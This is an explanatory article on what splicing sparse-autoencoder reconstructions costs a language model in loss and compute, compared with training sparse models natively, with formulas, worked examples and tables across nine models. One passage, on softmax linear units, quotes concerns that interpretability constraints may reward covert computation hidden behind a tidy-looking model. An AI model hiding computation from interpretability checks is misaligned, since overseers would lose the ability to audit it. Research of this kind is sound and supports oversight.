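# What sparse-autoencoder reconstructions cost a language model, compared with training it sparse from the start

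## The two routes to a readable model and what each one costs

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good, but does nothing to keep the weights, or the intermediate results they produce, in a form a person can follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out. Much of their work relies on sparsity, because a computation is easier to follow when only a few of its parts matter at any moment.

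Researchers can get a sparse description of a model in two ways. In the post-hoc route, they train a dense model as usual and then learn a sparse description of its intermediate results. In the native route, they train a model whose activations, weights or output layer must be sparse or interpretable from the start. A post-hoc description is imperfect, so the model predicts worse when the description replaces the original results. A natively sparse model needs more compute than an ordinary one, or predicts worse with the same compute. The capability or compute given up to make a model easier to understand is usually called the interpretability tax. The two taxes are hard to compare because they fall on different people and show up in different measurements.

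### Activations, neurons and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

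The attention heads $h$ bring in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. An activation is the value of any of these vectors on a particular input. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token.

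Cross-entropy measures how good those probabilities are. It is the average of $-\ln p$ over a large text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. At a loss of 2 nats per token, the geometric mean of $p$ is about 0.135. A rise of 0.1 nats from any starting loss multiplies that mean by about 0.905.

Some neurons in a language model stand for one concept, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They gave a network five artificial features to store in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right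 angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, because one active feature looks a little like several others being slightly active. If features are rarely active, they rarely interfere, and the network gains more from the additional features than it loses to the noise. The hypothesis for real models is that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one, though Elhage and colleagues said it is unclear how far results from toy networks carry over.

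Superposition is why nobody can simply read the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* points out that weights are the natural thing to read, because each one describes the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But that description helps little when both units mix several features. The residual stream is even harder to read because its coordinate axes have no special status. Rotating them, and the surrounding weights to match, would give the same model.

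### A sparse reconstruction and its error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to undo the packing. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained early SAEs on the Pythia models and found their features easier to explain than neurons. The training objective penalised the total size of the feature activations, which encourages sparsity but also shrinks every activation towards zero.

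Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty by fixing the number of active features directly. Their TopK autoencoder has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned offset. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces a score for one feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the directions for the kept features, each multiplied by its score. The loss is the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$.

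A small example shows where the error comes from. Suppose the activation is $x = (5, 3, 1)$ and the dictionary has four directions: the three coordinate axes and $(0, -0.6, 0.8)$. If the offset is zero and each score is the dot product of $x$ with a direction, the scores are 5, 3, 1 and −1. With $k = 2$, the autoencoder keeps the 5 and the 3 and returns $(5, 3, 0)$. The error, $(0, 0, 1)$, has squared length 1, against 35 for $x$, a loss of about 3%. With $k = 1$, the reconstruction is $(5, 0, 0)$ and the loss is about 29%. With $k = 3$, the reconstruction is exact, but replacing three numbers with three active features doesn't simplify anything. Researchers usually report the same quantity over many activations as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations.

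A three percent error in the reconstruction can cause a large error in the model's computation, depending on what later layers do with the missing piece. Suppose a later neuron weights the three entries by $(0, 1, -4)$ and outputs zero whenever the sum is negative. On the original activation the sum is $3 - 4 = -1$, so the neuron outputs zero. On the reconstruction the sum is 3, so the neuron fires.

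For this reason researchers also test reconstructions by splicing. They replace an activation with its reconstruction while the model is running and let the rest of the model continue from there. The splice cost is the resulting rise in next-token cross-entropy, measured in nats per token.

A transcoder has almost the same design as an SAE but a different target. An SAE reproduces the vector that it receives. A transcoder receives the input to an MLP layer and predicts that layer's *output*, so it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs with the loss

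$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z_{TC}(x) \rVert_1$$

where $z_{TC}(x)$ holds the feature activations and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The change of target matters for tracing computations. An SAE feature is typically a blend of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the link between a feature before the MLP and a feature after it holds only for the input at hand. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier to the later is the earlier one's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder direction with the later one's encoder direction. Anyone can compute that number from the weights once, and it holds for all inputs.

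Transcoder features do not seem harder to read than SAE features, either. In a small blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both on one layer of Pythia-410M. They saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the design by letting each feature contribute to the outputs of its own layer and all later ones. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with sparse substitutes like these gives a replacement model.

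### Three meanings of "sparse"

The two routes often impose different kinds of sparsity, and the literature uses one word for all of them.

Activation sparsity means that each feature is active on only a few inputs. A TopK autoencoder has it by construction. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee that the connections between features are sparse, so a few dozen active features at one layer may each influence thousands at the next.

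Circuit sparsity means that most features have no connection to most other features. Someone tracing a computation step by step needs this sparsity because fewer connections leave less to trace.

Weight sparsity means that most entries in the model's weight matrices are zero. It also makes circuits sparse if the model's own neurons and residual-stream channels are taken as the features, because a zero weight is a missing connection. Another way to get sparse circuits is to train autoencoders so that each later feature depends on few earlier ones. Zeroing weights is the most direct way, and it leaves no small leftover weights from interference. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model.

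$L_0$ counts non-zero entries, but in an autoencoder these are the features active on a token, while in a weight-sparse model they are weights. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few blocks of the network, are also called "sparse", but almost all of their weights are non-zero.

### What the reconstruction leaves out, and who pays for it

Training a sparse autoencoder on a dense model leaves the model unchanged, so it predicts as well as before. It is therefore unclear whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error should count as a drop in the model's performance.

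The argument for counting the splice cost rests on the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), defines this error as $e = h - (b + Dz)$, where $h$ is the activation, $D$ the dictionary, $z$ the feature activations and $b$ an offset, so $h = b + Dz + e$ exactly. The running model uses all of $h$, but an explanation in terms of features covers only $b + Dz$. If removing $e$ makes the predictions worse, then later layers were using something in $e$ that the explanation leaves out, and the splice cost measures how much this omission affects the predictions.

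Splice cost is an imperfect test of an explanation. A splice cost of zero would not prove the explanation right, because a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately without using the same internal mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) credits this point to the researcher Chris Olah. A high splice cost may partly reflect an activation unlike any the later layers received in training, which they handle badly for reasons unrelated to missing features. Still, if an explanation's substitute predicts much worse than the model, the explanation clearly leaves something out.

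The reconstruction error $e$ affects whoever relies on the explanation. Suppose an auditor wants to show that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. Elhage and colleagues argued in the toy-model paper that such a claim requires a list of *all* the model's features. Any computation in $e$ is missing from that list. Ordinary users notice nothing. An engineer editing a feature can also avoid the damage by taking the original activation and adding only the change made by the edit, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, which leaves $e$ unchanged.

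Users get a worse model only when someone runs it on the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the original activations, perhaps to guarantee that the model uses only the part people understand. The drop in performance can be large. When Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the output of their biggest autoencoder, its loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute.

A natively sparse model has no better version to fall back on, so its lower performance affects every prediction, including those for users who never look inside it. *Toy Models of Superposition* compared the two approaches in 2022. Elhage and colleagues wrote that finding the features after training removes the worry about damaging performance. But the search is harder, because nobody knows how many features to look for, building the dictionary for a large model is a huge engineering problem, and the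 model contains whatever superposition training left in it. In their toy networks, a penalty on the hidden activations easily removed superposition during training, but it also raised the loss.

Elhage and colleagues expected that forbidding superposition would greatly reduce the performance of real language models. Many useful features are extremely rare (a person of modest fame might come up less than once in a million tokens), and superposition stores rare features most efficiently, so forbidding it is a bit like shrinking the model. But they also saw a way around the problem. Training is limited by arithmetic, and the number of neurons is limited only because the standard architecture computes every neuron for every token. If hardware could skip all the silent neurons, a model could have a separate neuron for each feature, and superposition would probably lose its advantage. Mixture-of-experts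 models already skip some neurons. They thought that skipping all the silent ones was likely too optimistic, and they also suggested a hybrid approach of training a model with less superposition and then decoding what remains.

### Softmax linear units and the phrase "interpretability tax"

One early attempt at the native route in language models came from the AI company Anthropic a few months before the toy-model paper. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the MLP layers with a new one, the softmax linear unit (SoLU):

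$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a vector into positive numbers that sum to one, with most of the total going to the largest entries. Multiplying a vector by its softmax, entry by entry, lets large entries suppress small ones, so $(4, 1, 4, 1)$ becomes roughly $(2, 0, 2, 0)$. A feature on a single neuron, such as $(4, 0, 0, 0)$, stays about the same, while one spread evenly over four neurons, such as $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, shrinks to a quarter of its size. The multiplication therefore favors putting features on single neurons during training.

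The neurons became more readable, but the models got worse. A SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. According to the paper, companies would have to spend millions of dollars more to train a model of equal performance, which it called "a tough sell".

The team added a LayerNorm, which rescales a vector to a standard size, directly after the SoLU, and this seemed to restore the lost performance. The model came within 5% of the baseline in equivalent model size, or about 0.01 nats in most cases. In blind tests on models of up to 40 layers, evaluators could quickly find a meaning for about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers the gain was much smaller, with 42% compared with 33%. The team later lost some confidence in this measure because evaluators had looked only at the text that activated each neuron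 most strongly.

However, the paper also reported that the LayerNorm makes superposition possible again. LayerNorm restores the size of any vector that SoLU has shrunk as a whole, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can pass through the SoLU as a faint pattern and come out of the LayerNorm at full strength. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to either word. The check was informal and not blind, but it fits well with the performance figures, which show that the lost capability returned when superposition became possible again.

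This result prompted an early use of the phrase "interpretability tax". In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, the writer Gwern called the finding extremely concerning: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." Gwern asked whether there is such a tax, so that every method ends up rewarding covert algorithms inside a network that looks tidy. Gwern compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learns to hide information about the original picture in its output. Gwern also worried that researchers keep the methods whose models look readable and perform almost as well as unreadable ones, and that some of those methods may pass only because they are too weak to detect the hidden computation.

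The SoLU experiment supports the modest version of this. Gradient descent exploited the freedom that LayerNorm left, which requires no intent from the network, and one experiment cannot show that *every* method ends the same way. But it does mean that the native route can't be judged by loss alone. If a constrained model matches the baseline's loss, either it became interpretable without performing worse or the constraint left a loophole. The post-hoc route is easier to check, because whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is an explicit vector that anyone can delete and measure. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, has since raised the same doubt about weight-sparse models, with evidence that the neat circuits researchers extract from them do not match what the models compute.

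Later writers mostly dropped this darker sense and used the phrase to mean a loss of capability. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Adebayo (2026) argues from models of widely varying size that interpretability and capability can improve together when interpretability is part of training, and rejects the common view of interpretability as a tax on capability.

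## Measuring the loss from one inserted reconstruction

The loss added by sparse-autoencoder reconstructions is easier to measure than the loss added by training a model sparse from the start, because the original model serves as the baseline. In recent measurements, inserting one reconstruction at a middle layer raised the loss by about 0.08 to 0.24 nats per token. The increase can vary several-fold with choices that papers often describe only in an appendix.

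### The procedure

1. Choose a model and a place in it, usually the residual stream after one layer.
2. Choose the number of features in the dictionary and the number $k$ that may be active on any token.
3. Run the model over training text, store the activations at that place, and train the autoencoder on them.
4. Run the model on text that the autoencoder has not seen, and record the cross-entropy.
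5. Run the same text again, splicing in the reconstruction at the chosen layer for every token, and record the cross-entropy again.
6. Subtract the first loss from the second to get the splice cost.

Many papers add a run with the activation deleted, so that they can report the loss recovered, the share of that damage which the reconstruction repairs. Most also report the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, as *SharedSAE* (2026) does for a single dictionary that serves several language models. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities, $q$ the spliced model's, and $t$ the token that actually came next. Averaged over the text, the two measures are

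$$\Delta\text{CE} = \Big\langle \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)} \Big\rangle, \qquad \text{KL} = \Big\langle \sum_{v} p(v) \ln \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \Big\rangle$$

The change in loss from inserting the reconstruction and the KL divergence both average the log ratio of the original model's probability for a token to the spliced model's. The change in loss uses only the token that occurred, while the KL divergence uses every token $v$ in the vocabulary, weighted by the original model's probabilities. If those probabilities matched the distribution of the text exactly, the two averages would be equal. In practice the averages differ, and only the change in loss can be negative.

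Suppose the original model gives three candidate words 50%, 40% and 10%, and the spliced model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first word comes next, the cross-entropy is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that lowered the cross-entropy when spliced in, yet its KL divergence was 495 on the paper's scale, compared with 109 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder with the same 64 active features. The paper's explanation is that the autoencoder drops parts of the activation that don't help predict the next token, which sharpens the prediction. That may be useful, but KL divergence is the safer measure for auditing the original model, because such an autoencoder describes a different and slightly better one.

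In an early measurement from 2023, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, and the model's perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text, rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy, so the cross-entropy rose by $\ln 40 - \ln 25 = \ln 1.6$, or 0.47 nats. They listed this among their limitations, as evidence that their dictionaries failed to capture everything in the layer.

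### Splice costs in nine models

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this loss in nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, using the same procedure for each. They recorded the residual stream after the middle layer on five million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK autoencoders on these activations, with 64 active features and a dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream (3,072 features for GPT-2 and 16,384 for Llama-3.1-8B). Then they inserted one autoencoder into each model and ran the model on 256 held-out passages, which gave about 18,000 predictions per model.

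| Model | Loss before splicing (nats) | Splice cost (nats) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 99.56% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 97.96% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 98.97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 99.14% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 98.72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 99.17% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 99.96% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 95.33% |
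| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 93.33% |

Splicing in a reconstruction multiplies the typical probability of the right token by 0.92 at best and 0.79 at worst. Model size doesn't predict the increase in loss. Within the Pythia family, the increase falls from 0.176 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.108 at 1.4 billion, then more than doubles at 6.9 billion. Since each figure comes from one autoencoder at one layer, the jump could be a quirk of that layer or that training run.

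Variance explained doesn't predict how much inserting a reconstruction raises the model's loss either. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained in the table but also the smallest increase in loss, while Qwen-2.5-7B has nearly perfect variance explained and the fourth-largest increase.

These measurements are for fairly small dictionaries. Delisle and Tan's own autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had 9,216 and 14,336 features, while some of the public Gemma Scope autoencoders they also examined have about 64,000 or 128,000. The measurements are also for one layer at a time, so they give little information about a model with reconstructions inserted at every layer.

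### What each choice does to the number

Inserting a reconstruction raises the loss less when more features are active. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small Pythia models, reports that at the middle layer of Pythia-70M the loss rose by 63% with 8 active features, 42% with 16, 27% with 32 and 16% with 64. A larger dictionary also helps. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that doubling the dictionary cut the reconstruction error by 12%, and doubling the active features from 64 to 128 cut it by 24%.

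*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that the choice of $k$ is not just a tradeoff between readability and accuracy, because an autoencoder with too few active features learns the wrong ones. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* shows that a lower error doesn't guarantee a better explanation, using an artificial dataset whose true features were known. With one active feature allowed, a trained autoencoder reconstructed the data much better than one built from the true features, but the trained autoencoder's features were mixtures of many true ones.

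The added loss depends a good deal on the layer. Delisle and Tan spliced similar autoencoders into Pythia-1.4B at layers 3, 12 and 23 (the last, counting from zero) and got losses of 3.25, 3.23 and 3.67 nats. The untouched model's loss is the same each time, so splicing at the last layer added 0.44 nats more than splicing at the middle one. This difference is larger than any added loss in the table above.

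The rise in loss also depends on how long the autoencoder was trained. In the research log, every autoencoder was first trained on 10 million tokens, and two of them, with 32 active features, were then retrained on 100 million. The rise in loss shrank from 27% to 10% in Pythia-70M and from 29% to 8% in Pythia-410M. The larger model looked slightly harder to reconstruct after the short training but slightly easier after the long training. A large rise in loss may therefore come from an undertrained autoencoder rather than a model that is hard to reconstruct.

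The evaluation text should resemble the training text in length as well as content. In GPT-2 small, autoencoders trained on 128-token passages reconstruct much later positions badly, so inserting their reconstructions there raises the model's loss more, especially in the early layers. For chat models, the way the training text is divided also affects the result. *Breaking the Block* (2025) compared the common practice of training on fixed-length blocks with a method that keeps the data continuous. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the continuous method reduced the KL divergence from about 0.001–0.002 to about 0.000002. It gave the lowest divergence in 11 of 12 configurations; the exception used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

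The riskiest choice is how to handle the first token. In many models, early MLP layers write a few very large values, called massive activations, into the residual stream at the first token and sometimes at a few others. Later attention heads attend heavily to those tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. An autoencoder needs to reproduce these values, but they are very different from ordinary activations, so some researchers leave them out of the training data.

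Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without the activations whose size was more than ten times the median, then spliced in the reconstructions at every token, including the outliers. Compared with standard autoencoders, this raised the spliced loss from 4.11 to 5.32 nats in GPT-2 and from 2.50 to 2.87 in Qwen. Yet on ordinary tokens, the new GPT-2 autoencoder reconstructed the activations slightly better than the standard one. A spliced loss therefore means little unless the paper says which tokens were spliced. An evaluator who left the few outlier tokens alone would probably have judged the two GPT-2 autoencoders about equal, while one who spliced every token would have measured a loss 1.2 nats higher for the new one.

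### One direction can dominate the reconstruction score

Massive activations also explain how an autoencoder can score 99.96% and still damage the model. They point in roughly the same direction and are so large that most of the variance in a layer lies along that direction, called the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance.

Write $w_1$ for PC1's share of the variance. The reconstruction error has a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up. If $F_1$ is the fraction of variance unexplained along PC1 and $F_\perp$ the fraction unexplained in all other directions, then

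$$\text{FVU} = w_1 F_1 + (1 - w_1) F_\perp$$

One large, constantly recurring direction is easy to reconstruct, so $F_1$ is close to zero. Dropping that term leaves

$$\text{FVU} \approx (1 - w_1) F_\perp, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \frac{F_\perp}{\text{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen, the factor is $1/0.00112$, or about 890, so the reported error of 0.037% corresponds to an error of 33% outside PC1. Delisle and Tan measured both quantities directly in all nine models, and the approximation held to within 0.2%.

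Qwen depends heavily on the dominant direction, PC1. Replacing its value along PC1 with the average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. An autoencoder has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but doing so is easy and accounts for nearly all of the score, so the score barely reflects how well the autoencoder reconstructs the other directions.

Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models but not in others. It lowers PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen the share stays at 99.7%. Context length also affects the result, because a single huge activation makes up less of the total variance in a longer passage. One public autoencoder for Pythia-160M leaves 2.4% of the variance unexplained on 128-token passages and 11.9% on 2,049-token passages. Outside PC1, its error is 19% and 18%, so it performs about equally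 well at both lengths.

Scores from different public releases are therefore hard to compare. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders, the error outside PC1 is typically 2–5% larger than the reported error. For Gemma Scope 2, it is about twice the reported error. For Qwen Scope, it is typically about 99 times the reported error with every token included, but at the early and middle layers it nearly equals the reported error once the evaluator removes the 0.8% of activations that are extreme.

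The same inflation can make larger models look easier to interpret. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports that, with 8 active features, variance explained rose from 81% in Pythia-70M to 96% in Pythia-410M. The squared error per token also rose, from 44 to 161, so the score improved only because the variance grew faster, from 227 to 4,131. Inserting the reconstruction raised the loss by 66% in the smaller model and 76% in the larger one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the larger model may not be worse off, but the increase in loss was not visibly smaller despite the much better score.

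### Bypassing the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to stop asking the autoencoder to rebuild PC1. They subtract the average activation $\mu$, remove the component along PC1, and train the autoencoder on what remains. When they splice, they add the original component back:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + \text{SAE}\big(x - \mu - c\,v_1\big) + c\,v_1, \qquad c = v_1^\top (x - \mu)$$

Here $v_1$ is a unit vector along PC1. The bypass carries one number per token, $c$, past the autoencoder without error.

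| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance missed outside PC1 | Splice cost with bypass (nats) | Reduction in splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 14% | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 11% | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 15% | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 23% | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 28% | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 26% | 0.086 | 3.2% |
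| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 33% | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 21% | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 22% | 0.078 | 2.8% |

(The third column describes the standard autoencoders, before the bypass.)

The bypass helps Qwen far more than the other models, probably because PC1 had been occupying so many of its autoencoder's active features. On tokens with massive activations, the standard autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen all use about 63 of their 64 active features on directions that overlap with PC1. Qwen's autoencoder also uses about 27 features that way on ordinary tokens, compared with 3 for GPT-2 and 1 for Pythia-1.4B. The bypass frees those features to represent everything else. The share of variance outside PC1 that Qwen's autoencoder misses drops from 33% to 22%, and the loss added by inserting its reconstruction drops from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. Tokens with massive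 activations make up less than 2% of the text but account for two-thirds of the reduction in error outside PC1.

The bypass uses one more number per token than the standard autoencoder. To offset this, Delisle and Tan retrained with 63 active features, and on Qwen the bypass kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction and most of the improvement in loss. Anyone reading the explanation still has to account for the extra number, which is active on every token, but that seems a small drawback.

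The gains in the other models are less certain. When Delisle and Tan repeated the comparison with three autoencoders per method and 64 passages, GPT-2's gain disappeared (the loss was 4.1144 nats with both the standard autoencoder and the bypass). Pythia-1.4B's gain was again about 0.011 nats.

Another test on Qwen shows that variance explained, the usual score, can be a poor guide to spliced loss. One autoencoder was trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that no direction dominates. It had 2.4 times the total error of the standard autoencoder, and so explained less variance, but its spliced loss was lower, at 2.465 nats compared with 2.505.

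Correcting for PC1 makes the reconstruction score less misleading, but the corrected score still doesn't predict how much the loss rises when the reconstruction is spliced in. Of the nine autoencoders, Pythia-70M's misses the least variance outside PC1, yet it causes the second-largest increase in loss. For a small error, the change in loss is approximately $g^\top(\hat{x} - x)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. The change therefore depends on how strongly the rest of the model responds to each direction, whereas the reconstruction score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it.

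### Reconstruction errors compared with random errors

In March 2024 the researcher Wes Gurnee reported that autoencoder errors seemed to do more damage than their size suggests. Using autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Gurnee replaced activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence, with a gap at every layer. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of only one token, so it wasn't caused by errors accumulating across the passage. Gurnee called the errors pathological because they appeared to be systematic and to fall where the model was sensitive.

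The finding raised a concern about fitting autoencoders to a model that has already been trained. If an autoencoder's errors are unusually harmful for their size, training it to make them smaller might not help much.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed the result, but questioned the comparison with random errors. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a random error mostly disturbs directions that the model seldom uses. To make errors more like real variation, they took the difference between two other activations, either real ones or random ones with matching statistics, and scaled it to the length of the autoencoder's error. These errors generally did about as much damage as the autoencoder's.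 At layer 6 the damage was nearly the same for autoencoders with various numbers of active features, although the match was poorer at some other layers.

This looks like the better comparison, and it changes what Gurnee's result means. Random errors are unusually harmless, and autoencoder errors are about as harmful as any realistic disturbance of the same size. Two other papers fit this reading. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations gradually towards various targets and recorded when the model's output suddenly changed. Reconstructions behaved mostly like real activations, with a small systematic shift. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it cannot. The unpredictable part's share of the rise in cross-entropy was roughly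 proportional to its size, so the damage did not come from one especially harmful component.

Within a given model, smaller errors should still do less damage, except in the layers where Lee and Heimersheim's match was poor. But most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, and it may not carry over to a model like Qwen, where a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance.

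## Converting the loss into pretraining compute

If splicing in a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raises a language model's loss by 0.1 nats, the setback is minor for a weak model and serious for a strong one. Weak models improve by whole nats as they learn which words are common and how sentences fit together. Strong models have already made those gains, and they need a large increase in compute to lower the loss by each further hundredth of a nat. Adding 0.1 nats can therefore cancel the benefit of most of the compute spent on a strong model, even though it lowers the typical probability of the right token by only about a tenth.

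Researchers use two measures to interpret the increase in loss from a splice. Loss recovered compares this increase with the increase from deleting the activation. The compute-equivalent fraction compares the spliced model with ordinary models trained on less compute. The two can give very different impressions of the same splice. For one splice in GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2% and the compute-equivalent fraction was 10%.

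### Loss recovered

Let $L_0$ be the original model's loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ its loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and $L_{\text{del}}$ its loss when zeros replace the activation. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_0}{L_{\text{del}} - L_0}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as zeros scores 0%.

The denominator makes almost any reconstruction look good, because it is based on the model's loss when zeros replace the residual stream. The later layers then have no information about the text, not even the current token, so the model does little better than guess at random.

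Delisle and Tan's measurements on the Pythia models show how weak the baseline is. These models choose among about 50,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}000$, or 10.82 nats. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.967 nats for the intact Pythia-6.9B, and splicing in the sparse-autoencoder reconstructions raised it by 0.238. If deleting the residual stream raised the loss to that of uniform guessing, loss recovered would be $1 - 0.238/(10.82 - 2.967)$, or 97%. By the same formula, replacing the whole model with Pythia-1.4B, which has a loss of 3.190 on the same text, would recover 97.2%. Replacing it with Pythia-70M, which has about a hundredth of Pythia-6.9B's parameters, would recover 80%.

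A less damaging baseline replaces the activation with its average over many tokens instead of zeros. Another uses the loss of a model that predicts words only from how often each one occurs. Both shrink the denominator and so give lower, more informative scores, but every score then needs its baseline stated next to it.

Loss recovered is fine for ranking autoencoders when the model, layer and baseline are fixed, because it then only rescales the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstructions, which leaves the order unchanged. But a score of 97% does not mean that the model keeps 97% of its ability. Readers also can't convert the percentage back into nats unless the paper reports the original loss and the loss after deletion.

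### The GPT-4 measurement

Both figures for GPT-4 come from Gao and colleagues, who trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the model's activations from 40 billion tokens. They argued that pretraining compute was the more natural measure and gave the 98.2% in a footnote.

The 10% figure comes from splicing the autoencoder into the residual stream at one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, with passages of only 64 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the team found that splicing did more damage deeper in the network, so a splice halfway through GPT-4 might have done less damage. Longer passages might have raised the figure, because later tokens were harder to reconstruct. The team also ran short of compute before the autoencoder had finished improving, so a different training budget would have changed the figure too.

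The 10% figure also doesn't mean that people understood 10% of GPT-4. The splice keeps whatever the features capture, whether or not anyone can explain them, and Gao and colleagues reported that many of the GPT-4 features they sampled still responded to unrelated things. In a stricter test on GPT-2 small, they automatically generated an explanation for each feature, a list of short word patterns that should activate it. They then replaced the feature's real activation with the value predicted from its explanation and measured the loss again. The explained features captured more of GPT-2 than a weak baseline, a table of which words tend to follow each word.

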